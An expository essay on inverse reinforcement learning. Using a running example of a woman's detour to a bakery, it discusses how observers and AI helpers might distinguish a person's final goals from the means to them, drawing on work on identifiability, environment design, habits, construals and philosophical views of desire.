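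A slight change that affects every step can be enough to tell an agent's ends from its means. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares where an agent sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring square, 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. They recovered the true reward function from the agent's behaviour in the two environments, but they knew that behaviour exactly. When two environments are almost alike, small errors in estimating how often someone takes each action can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

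Differences in patience can also separate immediate from future reward, because an impatient person gives less weight to what a step leads to. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Their program learned rewards from an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, but these were wrong even though they reproduced the agent's behaviour. When they added the behaviour of an agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with a small numerical error.

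Different discount factors are not always enough, however. If each action has only one possible result, a chain of choices must also connect all the states, where each choice is between one state and the next in the chain. The bakery street and the direct street are connected because the woman chooses between them at the corner. If she never had such choices, knowing how patient she was wouldn't help.

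Two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience would be hard to find, so a deadline may be a more practical source of evidence. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes identify a single agent's rewards from how its behaviour changes as a known end point approaches. If the woman is about to move abroad, she has little reason to stock up on bread or keep up a useful acquaintance on her last evening, but she may still want to sit in the bakery. The result requires the reward for each step to stay the same throughout, which would not hold if her last visit were sentimental. It also requires the observer to know how much the final state is worth to her.

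### Rewards that no choice reveals

Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the environment includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. The woman may be happier on sunny days, but she can't make the sun shine, so none of her choices depends on how much she likes it.

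This ambiguity often does no harm. In another of their simulations, a wind blew the agent one square off course at each step. After seeing four agents under different patterns of wind, a learner still couldn't identify the reward function, but it could work out the best behaviour under any other pattern. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward function that fits the environments already seen will work in a new one if and only if watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the rewards.

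In a simulation of a firm deciding how much to invest, the observer had 552 independent equations but needed 799 to identify the rewards. The observer could still predict the firm's behaviour in a more volatile economy. Rolland and colleagues could also identify the exact rewards when they assumed that these were a weighted sum of the firm's output, capital and investment.

A helper can cause trouble if it has powers the person lacks. A helper can't tell from the woman's choices whether she would like the bakery to open later, because she has never controlled its hours. If it could change the hours, it would have to find out some other way.

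### Choosing what to change

So far, the observer has not been able to choose the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose it. They distinguish two reasons why the learner might fail to identify a reward function. The first is that different numbers can represent the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead a perfect planner to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the learner doesn't need to choose between them. The second is that the learner hasn't yet tried an environment where two different reward functions would lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose any environment can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

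*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a particularly simple method, in which the learner can also add its own rewards, such as payments. In each place, the person can either stay for good or move permanently to a reference place with a reward of 0. The learner adds a payment or charge for staying, watches what the person does, and adjusts the amount.

Suppose the bakery's reward is between −1 and 1, and home is the reference place. With no payment, the woman stays at the bakery, so its reward is at least 0. With a charge of 0.5, she goes home, so its reward is at most 0.5. Each further task halves the range. After seven tasks, the range is about 0.016 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true reward. Each demonstration includes what she would do in every place, so the learner can test all the places at once, and the number of tasks doesn't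 grow with the number of places.

This works because staying at the bakery leads to nothing else. The woman can't take the loaf to her mother, so any reason to stay must come from the bakery itself. But the method assumes that the thousandth hour there is worth as much to her as the first, and most people wouldn't want to stay indefinitely in a shop, even if they enjoy visiting it for ten minutes.

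In practice, a learner has fewer environments to choose from. Amin and Singh also study a learner with a fixed list, and show that repeatedly picking the one expected to reveal most comes close to the best possible selection. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2024, choose environments by the harm that the learner's uncertainty could do. Their measure is Bayesian regret, which is how much worse a plan is expected to do than the plan of someone who knew the true rewards. Each round has four steps:

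1. The learner draws a sample of reward functions from its current beliefs.
2. For each available environment, it finds the plan with the lowest regret, then selects the environment where even that plan has the highest regret.
3. It watches the person act there.
4. It updates its beliefs using everything it has seen so far.

Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the woman goes to the bakery for the pleasure of being there or for her mother's bread. Either would be worth 5 to her, minus 3 for the detour. On an ordinary evening, going to the bakery is the best plan in both cases, so its regret is 0. The same is true if roadworks raise the 3 to 4. But if a courier brings the bread, sending her straight home loses 2 if she enjoys the bakery, and sending her to the bakery loses 3 if she doesn't. The expected regrets are 1 and 1.5, so the better plan has a regret of 1. The learner therefore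 chooses an evening with the courier.

This is a sensible way to choose between the two explanations, but if she keeps going to the bakery out of habit, the learner will conclude that she enjoys it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze containing three goal squares and patches of lava. The person always walks to the nearest goal, so a learner that watched only one maze would never find the other two. By choosing three mazes in turn, the learner located all the goals and most of the lava. In tests that included continuous mazes and simulated physical control tasks, choosing environments made learning more efficient and the learned rewards more reliable when conditions changed. The researchers also prove that once the best plan's regret is 0 in every available environment, the average of the learner's remaining reward functions leads to the best behaviour in all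 of them, though the proof does not cover other environments.

Goal recognition design, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014, also changes the environment, but its purpose is to make people's destinations obvious sooner. The standard measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal. If the routes to a bakery and a pharmacy share their first six steps, the measure is 6. Blocking part of the shared route so that the two split after two steps reduces it to 2. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning (2024)* extends the approach to people who don't plan perfectly, including those whose discounting changes over time. The new layout helps an observer learn earlier that the woman is going to the bakery, but it doesn't help them learn whether she wants bread or company.

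### When a test misleads

A person can respond to a change only if she knows about it. On the first evening of the courier's deliveries, the woman may still go to the bakery for her mother's sake because nobody has told her about the courier. With the probabilities from the first table, her visit would normally favour an end over a means by 19 to 1. If there is a 40% chance that she hasn't heard about the courier, the ratio falls to about 2.3 to 1. A helper can tell her, but she may sensibly keep buying bread until the courier has proved reliable. What she does after a few weeks is therefore better evidence than what she does on the first evening.

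Some means and ends always occur together in ordinary life. Every visit to the bakery may have brought the woman both bread and a conversation, so nobody has seen her choose between them. The condition for predicting behaviour without identifying rewards suggests that the distinction doesn't matter while the two occur together, but a helper may be the first to separate them. Once it can deliver bread, she can have the bread without the conversation, and the helper can't tell from years of observation what she would prefer. It could offer one delivery, make it easy to refuse, and see whether she still goes out.

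Experiments on people also need their consent and take time and money. Moving obstacles in a simulated maze is easy, but a learner that closed a real bakery to see how its customers responded would harm the people it was meant to help. If it asks permission first, people may behave differently because they know about the test.

Natural changes, such as holidays and roadworks, avoid most of these problems, but they often change several things at once. On a public holiday, the bakery may be shut, the woman's relatives may be visiting, and she may not be coming from work. An observer would need to see several different holidays and closures to separate the effects.

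Amin and colleagues offer another way to learn without arranging experiments. The helper takes tasks as they come and proposes what to do, and the person corrects it only when the proposal is clearly worse than what she would have done. The helper keeps a range of possible reward functions and acts on the one in the middle. Each correction lets it discard about half of the range. For d unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε, the number of mistakes is at most:

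2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With 10 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee allows up to about 1,065 mistakes. The true number may be far lower, but the guarantee alone wouldn't reassure someone who had to make the corrections. The method also doesn't guarantee that the helper will identify the rewards. If the same task comes up every day, the helper can copy the first correction and never make another mistake, without learning which steps were means.

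### The assumption that the theorems share

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Amin and his co-authors assume perfect planning. Cao and colleagues assume a version of the softmax rule with known settings, as do Rolland and colleagues. Rolland's group acknowledges that people don't follow this idealised model and extends its results to a wider class of decision rules, but leaves open whether any of those rules describes people better.

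Two environments do allow a partial check. With 10 states and 4 actions, the behaviour in each environment supplies 30 independent numbers, so the observer has 60 in all. Only 39 numbers are needed to specify the reward function up to a constant. If the environments are sufficiently different, the observer can use the remaining 21 to detect that no reward function fits both. In that case, the observer has probably misunderstood how the person plans, or what she wants has changed.

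This check can't detect the simplest kind of habit. Suppose the woman turns left on 73% of evenings out of habit, wherever the street leads. She will still do so on 73% of evenings after the bakery has moved, exactly as if she liked the turn. More generally, if none of her action probabilities change between environments, a reward function fits her behaviour perfectly by making every habitual step rewarding in itself:

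R(s, a) = λ log P(a | s)

If the environments differ enough, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that this is the only reward function that fits, up to a constant. An observer who trusted the theorem would be certain that she enjoys her habits, and seeing her in more environments would only confirm it. To conclude otherwise, the observer would need a planner model that includes habit, or some other kind of evidence.

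### Asking hypothetical questions

An easier approach is to ask, "If your mother already had bread, would you still stop at the bakery?" The learner can ask this without closing any streets, and such questions can cover situations that have never happened. They also make the change clear to the person and let the learner vary one thing at a time, which natural changes seldom allow. The learner could even estimate a reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, for example by asking how long a detour she would accept just to sit there.

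Her answer is especially useful alongside her behaviour. If she says she would go straight home, but keeps stopping for weeks after the courier's deliveries begin, even though she knows about them, that suggests a habit. If she says she would still stop, and does, she may enjoy the visit or be keeping the custom. Asking about evenings when her relatives are away could help distinguish these.

But people often fail to recognise their own habits, as Mazar and Wood found. The woman may say she would still stop because she loves the place, when she has never considered going home another way. She may also give the answer that makes her look like a good daughter. A learner could therefore ask first and make real changes only when a wrong answer would matter. Before cancelling her bakery visits for good, for instance, it could offer a week of deliveries and then ask whether she missed going.

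## Whether behaviour or the hypothesis space settles the matter

The theorems about changed environments all assume that the learner knows how a person turns rewards into actions. In practice, it has to infer that too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this as a problem of splitting a person's behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. They show that behaviour alone can't determine the split. Applied to means and ends, the argument has four steps:

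1. Any behaviour fits many pairs of planner and reward function.
2. Watching the person in more environments narrows down the rewards only if the learner holds the planner fixed.
3. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't pick out the right one.
4. The line that a learner draws between means and ends therefore comes partly from what it assumed before it saw anything.

### One walk, many planners

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce the behaviour observed. The woman in the bakery example could then want anything, since her wants would not affect where she walks. This explanation predicts every step she takes. Nobody would believe it of a whole person, but habit is a believable version on a smaller scale.

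A different planner turns every means into an end. Suppose the woman is far-sighted, her mother's bread is worth 5 to her, and the detour costs her 3. Now imagine a short-sighted woman who considers only the reward of her next step, and set that reward equal to the value of the same step for the far-sighted woman:

R_short(s, a) = Q_far(s, a)

The softmax rule then gives both women the same probability of taking each step. The table compares turning left at the corner with going straight on, for β = 1.

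| Situation | Far-sighted woman: value of turning left | Short-sighted woman: reward for turning left | Chance that she turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother has no bread | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| A courier has already brought bread | −3 | −3 | 5% |

The far-sighted woman turns left as a means to an end. The short-sighted woman wants to turn left for its own sake, but only on evenings when her mother has no bread. Their behaviour doesn't distinguish them even when the courier brings bread, because a reward can depend on the whole situation. Yet they need opposite kinds of help. A delivery saves the far-sighted woman a detour, but it deprives the short-sighted woman of an evening when she would have found turning left rewarding.

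The theorems by Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the discount factor as known, which keeps the short-sighted woman out of the hypothesis space, and by requiring the rewards to stay the same when the environment changes. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the learner has to start with them.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

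Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be run to reproduce it. If running them takes another 50 bits of instructions, the pair must be at least 9,950 bits long, because otherwise there would be a shorter program for her behaviour. But someone who has the 10,000-bit program can easily build contrived pairs from it. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a short-sighted planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. If building each pair also takes about 50 bits of instructions, the contrived pairs are at most about 10,050 bits long, close to the shortest possible.

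The same kind of construction can attribute the opposite goal to her. It reverses the sign of every reward in the correct reward function and replaces the correct planner with one that chooses whatever the correct planner would choose for the opposite rewards. The new pair describes a woman who hates her mother having bread and is consistently very bad at preventing it. It predicts the same walk and is about as simple as the correct pair.

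Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is more complicated than the contrived ones. They point out that a realistic account of human planning has to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and change in response to argument. This shows that the right pair contains a lot of information. It is weaker evidence that the pair contains much more information than the behaviour does, since the shortest program that reproduces a brain's behaviour might also plan the way the brain does.

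If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to the wrong answer. The argument still holds if the conjecture is false, because the right answer may then be only as simple as the contrived ones, leaving the learner unable to choose between them.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. One could invent a programming language in which the right pair is written as a single character, but its inventor would already need to know which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that contrived pairs remain among the simplest when the measure includes computing time. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated would exclude the pairs described above, but one could build others that divide the complexity more evenly.

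### What other evidence can add

One objection is that behaviour includes what a person would do in situations that haven't arisen. Armstrong and Mindermann already allow for this, because their learner knows what the person would do in every state. Steinhardt and Evans, discussing learners with mistaken models, give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations, but most people would still hesitate to conclude that a helper should offer him cigarettes, because of what they know about addiction.

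Another objection is that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. If behaviour were as ambiguous as the theorem implies, one might expect them to disagree wildly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

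Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. In the puppet show with the two boxes, 20 of 24 eight-month-olds agreed, apparently because they had mistaken a means for an end. An appeal to evolution doesn't show it either, because evolution would have favoured assumptions that predict what others do, and the contrived pairs predict this just as well. A better defence is that people are similar to one another, so an observer who knows from her own case that she fetches bread for a reason has some grounds to think her neighbour does too.

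People can also say what they want. In the formal argument, speech is another kind of behaviour, which a planner that ignores rewards could also produce. The learner therefore needs an assumption about speech, such as that people usually know their reasons and report them truthfully. This is often more plausible than an assumption about how people choose routes, and the two can partly check each other. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

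Psychology and neuroscience offer another kind of evidence, because they can reveal how a decision came about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her excellent hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, and two exactly opposite reward functions could explain why. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to charm him, and think his confidence means he has that pair.

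If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, she is playing for money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below 50%, she is playing to lose. The code gives evidence about her goal that her action doesn't. But using this evidence depends on knowing that the part labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Even a complete account of the brain might leave open which part to count as what she wants. In Peysakhovich's model of the dieter, for example, each of the two systems has its own rewards.

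These objections weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. Nobody has to treat every contrived pair as a serious possibility, and evidence from speech or the brain can make some of them very implausible. But using each kind of evidence requires an assumption linking it to what people want.

### What a reward function can express

A learner also makes assumptions when it chooses a form for its hypotheses. As the concert queue example showed, rewards attached only to places can't reward arriving somewhere while penalising staying there, but rewards attached to steps can. Some wishes don't fit either form.

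Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with sentences. A goal's syntax is its form, such as a list of rewards, and its semantics is its meaning, which they take to be a ranking of ways of behaving. A particular form may not be able to express every meaning. They describe a 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues about rewards that depend only on the current situation, not on how the person got there. In some decision problems, no such reward function can separate the behaviour someone finds acceptable from the behaviour she doesn't.

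Suppose the woman can walk to work and back by either the bakery street or the park street. She doesn't care which, as long as she comes home the way she went. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for taking the bakery street in the morning and evening, and p₁ and p₂ the rewards for the park street. The two acceptable days earn b₁ + b₂ and p₁ + p₂, and the two unacceptable days earn b₁ + p₂ and p₁ + b₂. The acceptable days together earn the same total as the unacceptable days together, so the acceptable days can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

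A learner limited to such rewards might conclude that she is indifferent between the streets, and a helper would see no harm in sending her home the other way. She wants a pattern across the day's two trips, and values neither street for its own sake or as a means to something at the end of the day. The learner can represent this wish if it includes her morning route in its description of the evening's situation, or if it considers goals that concern whole sequences.

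Abel and Ho hold that reward shaping changes the form of a goal but not its meaning. On this view, some disagreements about whether an intermediate state has reward "in itself" are only about notation. The disagreement over the short-sighted woman is more substantial, because a courier's delivery ranks differently under the two accounts of her.

### Lists of goals and goals that a learner can invent

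People also have goals that nobody would think to include in a list of candidates. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. An observer who considered only shopping and convenience as goals would find his parking erratic.

To study such goals, Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. The researchers translated 98 games by hand into small programs that score a record of what a player does. The programs can specify sequences, using terms such as "then" and "until", and can require the player to throw a ball into a bin from a particular place. Carrying the ball to the bin would then earn nothing, even though the ball ends up in the same spot. A program can also require preparation that earns no points, such as putting the bin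 on the bed before the game starts.

This lets a learner represent some steps as preparation and others as part of what the person wants. It still can't show whether someone plays for fun, for practice or to amuse a child.

The games reused many of the same parts. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of the occurrences that Davidson and colleagues counted, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. Even a carefully compiled fixed list would therefore miss many goals, while a language for combining parts could express goals that nobody had thought of.

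Davidson and colleagues also built a program that generates new games, and another 100 people rated its output. When the generated games were of the same general type as human ones, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of real games on any of seven scales, including how human-like and how much fun they were. Games of types that no participant had invented did worse on several scales. Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour, but they haven't tested this. Such a prior would need to reflect how often people pursue each goal, not just whether it sounds like something a person might invent. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school.

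Language models offer a faster way to produce candidate goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people steer a robot arm. A language model receives a description of the scene and proposes likely goals. The system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal from the person's joystick movements. As the scene changes, the language model proposes new goals. Once the arm is holding a sponge, for instance, cleaning a plate becomes a likely goal, while putting the sponge in the microwave remains possible but unlikely. In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering the arm with this system and were more satisfied with it than with earlier methods.

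The probabilities of the candidate goals always add up to 1, so some goal looks best even when the right one is missing. Fu and colleagues reduce this danger by returning full control to the person when her movements fit none of the candidates. But their system uses "goal" for both tasks and subtasks, so it can list "pick up the sponge" and "open the oven" as alternatives without recording that someone might want the sponge to clean a plate.

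Other systems use language models for a different part of the calculation. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes one that predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what she did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* approximates the likelihood of each action with a language model's probabilities. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model chooses from a fixed list of goals for stacking blocks. In one sample answer, it gave every goal the same score because the observed move didn't distinguish them, as Bayes' rule requires when the likelihoods are equal.

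A language model trained on human writing presumably reflects many of the normative assumptions that people share, so it is unlikely to generate the hypothesis that someone enjoys turning left only when her mother has no bread. This makes such models useful, but they may also repeat common mistakes. For example, people underestimate how often they act out of habit, and their written explanations of their actions may too.

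### When the right hypothesis is missing

Statisticians call a model mis-specified when the truth lies outside the possibilities it includes. Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person: her abilities, her knowledge and her long-term plans. A learner that overestimates her abilities may infer that she dislikes an option that was never open to her.

Long plans are especially relevant to telling means from ends. In one example from the literature, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that models her plan could be right every day, but small errors in its model of the plan may cause more wrong predictions than the one it avoids.

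Suppose the first learner assigns probability 0.99 to another day of boring work, and so only 0.01 to what she does on day 100. If the second learner assigns probability 0.95 to each day's action, it fits the whole record about 1.6 times as well as the first. If it instead assigns 0.94, the first learner fits about 1.8 times as well, although it has mistaken the means for the end. That mistake would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first learner would expect her to keep doing the boring work.

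A better model of the plan should also predict details, such as which parts of the work she does first. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn against relying on it. In language modelling, systems that treated sentences as simple sequences predicted the next word better than systems based on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure.

The records available to a learner can make it harder to tell final goals from subgoals. A website's logs might record that a student reads course notes most days, but not that she later passes an exam and gets an internship. Such data include many steps toward people's goals but few of the outcomes they were working toward. Brief records of many people are also ambiguous, because two people doing different things may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

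Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from random error, becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. A learner that allows that she may discount the future inconsistently never becomes confident of this. Both observe the same delays, but only the second learner's hypothesis space includes a person who cares about the task and still puts it off.

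### What the person thinks she is looking at

A learner may also describe the world differently from the person it is watching. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. If she doesn't recognise it as one, nobody should infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Rane and colleagues call her simplified picture of the situation a construal, and infer it together with her rewards:

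P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

T̃ stands for what she thinks her actions lead to, which may differ from the true transitions T. Even a small difference can matter. Rane and colleagues use an earlier result to limit how much worse a learner can do on the real task if it ignores the construal:

gap ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D measures the largest difference between the true and imagined results of any step. With γ at 0.9, R_max at 1 and D at only 0.1, the worst-case limit on the loss is 9, even though no plan can earn more than 10.

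To test whether people take construals into account, the researchers showed 100 participants the paths of four imaginary people through three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the apparently solid blocks contained pale squares that people could walk through, but not all four realised this. After watching a person's three paths, participants judged which goal the person preferred and whether the person knew about the pale squares.

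| Person in the mazes | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Knows about the gaps, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about the gaps, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know about the gaps, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know about the gaps, prefers pink | 70% |

In the hardest case, the person reached the pink goal only once, because in the other two mazes the path to it went through a gap. A model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to this person preferring yellow. The model that also inferred the construal got the answer right, as did most participants. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's judgements across the four cases, compared with 0.76 for the other model.

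Four cases are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The instructions also told participants that people might overlook the gaps, and that everyone headed for their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this hypothesis when somebody supplies it, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves. Rane and colleagues also chose in advance which feature people might overlook, and acknowledge that real situations contain countless others.

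### Inferring values from other values

Many things people care about never show up in their choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Few people have had a chance to demonstrate this preference, but anyone can predict it from their wish to avoid injury.

He argues that a learner should represent the relations between a person's values instead of storing a separate number for each outcome. If Miriam gets vaccinated, an ordinary learner may record that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It then has no way to infer that she would also like to avoid flu by other means. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome o from its own reward and the difference it makes to other outcomes. For one further outcome x, his formula simplifies to:

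V(o) = r(o) + [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

In the bakery example, let r(o) be −3 for the detour, and let her mother having bread be worth 5 more than her mother having none. If the visit raises the chance of bread from 0.1 to 0.9, it is worth −3 + 0.8 × 5 = 1. If a courier makes the chance 0.9 whether or not she visits, the visit is worth −3. The formula separates the visit's value as a way of getting her mother bread from its value in itself. It also lets the learner predict that she would be glad of a spare loaf in her mother's freezer, even if nobody has ever put one there.

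This records what each action is for, which lists of places and rewards leave out. But the learner still has to find the right numbers. If it sees only that the visit is worth 1, it can't rule out that the visit has a reward of 1 and no useful effects. To infer that Miriam wants to avoid flu, it has to assume that she doesn't value vaccination for itself and isn't getting the injection to protect a grandparent or satisfy an employer. De Font-Reaulx presents a framework rather than a tested program. He leaves open what a helper should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that smoking is harmless.

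### Is there a fact about what she wants for itself?

De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, a kind of view philosophers call realism. On this view, the woman either wants to be in the bakery for its own sake or doesn't, even if no observer can find out. The contrived pairs of planner and reward are then false descriptions of her that happen to fit her behaviour. Evidence about her brain or her past could reveal the truth, and a learner that has run out of evidence should remain uncertain.

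Interpretivists think that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable in a certain way. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assign beliefs, desires and meanings together, in a way that makes the person largely rational and mostly right about the world. Dennett holds in *True Believers* that beliefs and desires are real patterns in people's behaviour, visible only to someone who treats those people as rational agents. On such views, the best overall interpretation isn't a guess at some further fact, and if two interpretations are equally good, there may be nothing that makes one of them correct.

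This gives an interpretivist a quick answer to some of the contrived pairs. If someone's supposed desires have no effect on what she does, or if she always acts against them, they are not her desires. So part of what it means to ascribe desires to her is to assume that she is roughly rational.

The short-sighted woman is harder to exclude, because she is perfectly rational about her peculiar rewards. To exclude her, an interpretivist has to say that wanting to turn left only when one's mother has no bread makes less sense than wanting one's mother to have bread. Dennett's list of basic desires, which people accept without asking for a further reason, helps. But using it relies on a view of what is worth wanting, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. A realist needs similar assumptions to decide which facts about the brain count as facts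 about ends.

The two views lead to the same practical advice as long as new evidence might help. They differ when the woman can't say whether she goes to the bakery for the bread or the company, and nothing in her behaviour or her brain favours either answer. A realist may think she has a final goal nobody has identified. An interpretivist may think the question has no answer yet, and that she could give it one by thinking about it or by having bread delivered for a week. Realists and interpretivists could both accept a proposal, mentioned by Steinhardt and Evans, to give more weight to choices people make after reflection, advice or a trial period. Someone would still have to decide how much reflection is enough and whose advice she should hear.
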